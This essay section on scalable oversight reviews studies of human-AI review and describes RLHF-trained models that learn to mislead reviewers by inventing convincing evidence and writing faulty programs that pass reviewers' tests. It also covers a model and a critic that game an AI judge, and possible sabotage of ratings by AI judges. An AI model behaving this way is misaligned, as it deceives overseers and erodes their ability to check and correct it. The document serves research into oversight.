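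Task-splitting helped when the parts were separate questions. It raised human accuracy by 25 points on long stories and 10 points on factual questions that required a search, although both figures come from a small number of questions. It made no difference on the deception tasks. The model split suspicious conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice, and left out the question of whether the assistant was being deceptive. If an AI chooses the parts, a person can answer all of them correctly and still miss the problem.

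The fact-checking result seems to be the exception. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. Shi and colleagues, as described earlier, also found no reliable way to choose between human and model answers.

### When a model learns from human approval

So far the AI's errors have stayed the same while people looked for them, but training can change those errors. If a model earns a reward whenever a reviewer approves its answer, it can raise its score by giving correct answers or by making errors the reviewer doesn't notice.

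Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long stories. They trained small language models with automatic rewards designed to imitate human approval. For programs, the reward was for passing the two simplest tests, because reviewers in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for a story question and ten for a program.

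Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first case, the catch rate fell from 59% to 35%. Reviewers didn't put in less effort; they used the full three minutes on story questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests reviewers thought of. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs could be fooled in the same way.

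A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, weakened part of this result. It found that the training program had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models had not seen the stories, so the model could not learn to answer correctly and the reward could not measure whether it had. When the team supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not rerun the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real reviewers often can't check a long source.

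Given the critique, the original figures are a poor guide to what well-run training does, but the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still holds. The disputed set-up is also worryingly similar to some thin oversight, where a reviewer sees a summary but not the document behind it. The reviewer then has little to judge by except plausibility, so their approval rewards it.

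More recent work shows a model gaming an AI judge that had the information it needed. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge's scores kept rising after the answers had started to get worse. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. But in early trials the critic also gamed the judge, winning almost every time by writing longer critiques, until the team limited their length.

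### Why repeated review may not compound

If one weak check isn't enough, several might seem to be. Suppose each round of review catches 20% of the errors that remain, and every error is equally easy to catch. After five rounds, the share left is

0.8⁵ = 0.33

Now suppose that reviewers catch half of the errors 40% of the time and never notice the other half. The first round again catches 20% of all errors, but after five rounds the share left is

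0.5 × 0.6⁵ + 0.5 = 0.54

| Rounds of review | Errors left if all are equally easy to catch | Errors left if half are never caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 33% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

A team that measured only the first round could not tell these cases apart. The second case is probably closer to the truth when every reviewer sees the same AI explanation or uses the same AI critic, because all of them are likely to miss an error that the critic misses.

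Each round also overturns some correct labels. On a two-class task, if every round corrects 20% of wrong labels and overturns 2% of correct ones, accuracy levels off at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or about 91%. A dataset that starts at 90% would gain less than one point, however many rounds it went through. A further round helps more if it brings something new, such as a source document or an expert who hasn't seen the earlier verdicts.

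### What a claim must show

A convincing claim that people can supervise an AI with AI help needs four things:

- *Results for the person alone, the AI alone and both together, on comparable items.* The AI should use its best available method, since a weak prompt makes the person's contribution look larger.
- *The catch rate on items the AI gets wrong.* Xu and colleagues' participants overtook the AI on the hardest questions without becoming significantly better at spotting its mistakes. The false overturn rate belongs beside the catch rate, as always.
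- *Right answers that don't depend on the AI.* GPT-4 scored far higher in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment when the people who supplied the reference labels had seen its suggestions.
- *Errors like those expected in use.* A method that catches ordinary mistakes may fail on the mistakes that remain after a model has trained on its verdicts, so the test has to include outputs from such a model.

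Jain and colleagues come closest. They reported all three accuracies, split the results by whether the AI was right, used separate reference labels, and took their sentences from real chatbot replies. They did not test the effect of training a model on the combined verdicts. Wen and colleagues studied the effect of training, but with a faulty set-up and without any AI help for the reviewers.

### Three positions on what to do

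#### Human judgement must remain the anchor

People who hold this view can accept that AI is often the better judge of facts. Their main point is that some questions are about what people want, and Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI on those. A model may predict human preferences well in familiar situations, but in a new one somebody has to ask people what they want. Trust is another reason to involve people, because an AI judge might share the errors of the system it checks or deliberately sabotage the ratings, and a second AI can't fully settle whether it has done either.

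Mitchell and colleagues add that if oversight is failing, developers should improve the conditions for it. They suggest interfaces that slow reviewers down at important moments, rotating people before their attention fades, and regular practice without the AI. Their paper doesn't test whether these measures raise the catch rate.

The overlap between models' errors supports this position, since even a large panel of LLM judges adds few independent votes. Tasks that record opinion also support it, because they have no right answer that an AI could know better than people do. But both are reasons to collect independent human judgements, not quick approvals of a model's answer, which mostly repeat that answer.

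#### Automatic checks and a few careful audits

The case for giving up thin approval is that it costs money, adds little information and makes unchecked data look checked. The same budget could pay for automatic checks on every item and blind audits of a random sample. In Anthropic's experiment, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. The critic models that McAleese and colleagues trained found more bugs than paid reviewers did.

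It is also hard to tell good approvals from bad ones by watching people work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers' confidence barely changed across tasks, while the share of defects they caught varied widely. An audit with known error rates avoids this guesswork.

This plan's weakness is that models can learn to get past automatic checks, as the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment showed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Careful audits would reveal common failures but could easily miss rare ones. To find rare and serious errors, a team would have to search for them deliberately as well as sample at random.

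#### An unsolved engineering problem

Others blame the poor results of human-AI teams on how developers have combined people and models. Shi and colleagues showed that people and models make different enough mistakes that a good combination can beat either alone. Jain and colleagues achieved some of this gain in fact-checking by changing which items people saw and what help they got. On this view, poor results from the worst designs are not a reason to abandon human review now.

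It is hard to know when to rely on the person's judgment. The AI's confidence was a useful guide in fact-checking, where it matched the AI's accuracy fairly well, but it failed on the deception tasks that matter most for safety. Xu and colleagues suggest looking inside the model for signs that it is confidently wrong, which may be a better guide. They tested only non-experts with one model, so experts might add more.

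A design that works at first may not keep working. In Jain and colleagues' study, the most effective form of help stopped working once people had more practice, even though the AI and the task stayed the same. A new model would also make different errors, so a developer who relies on a combination of people and AI would need to measure its performance again after each change.
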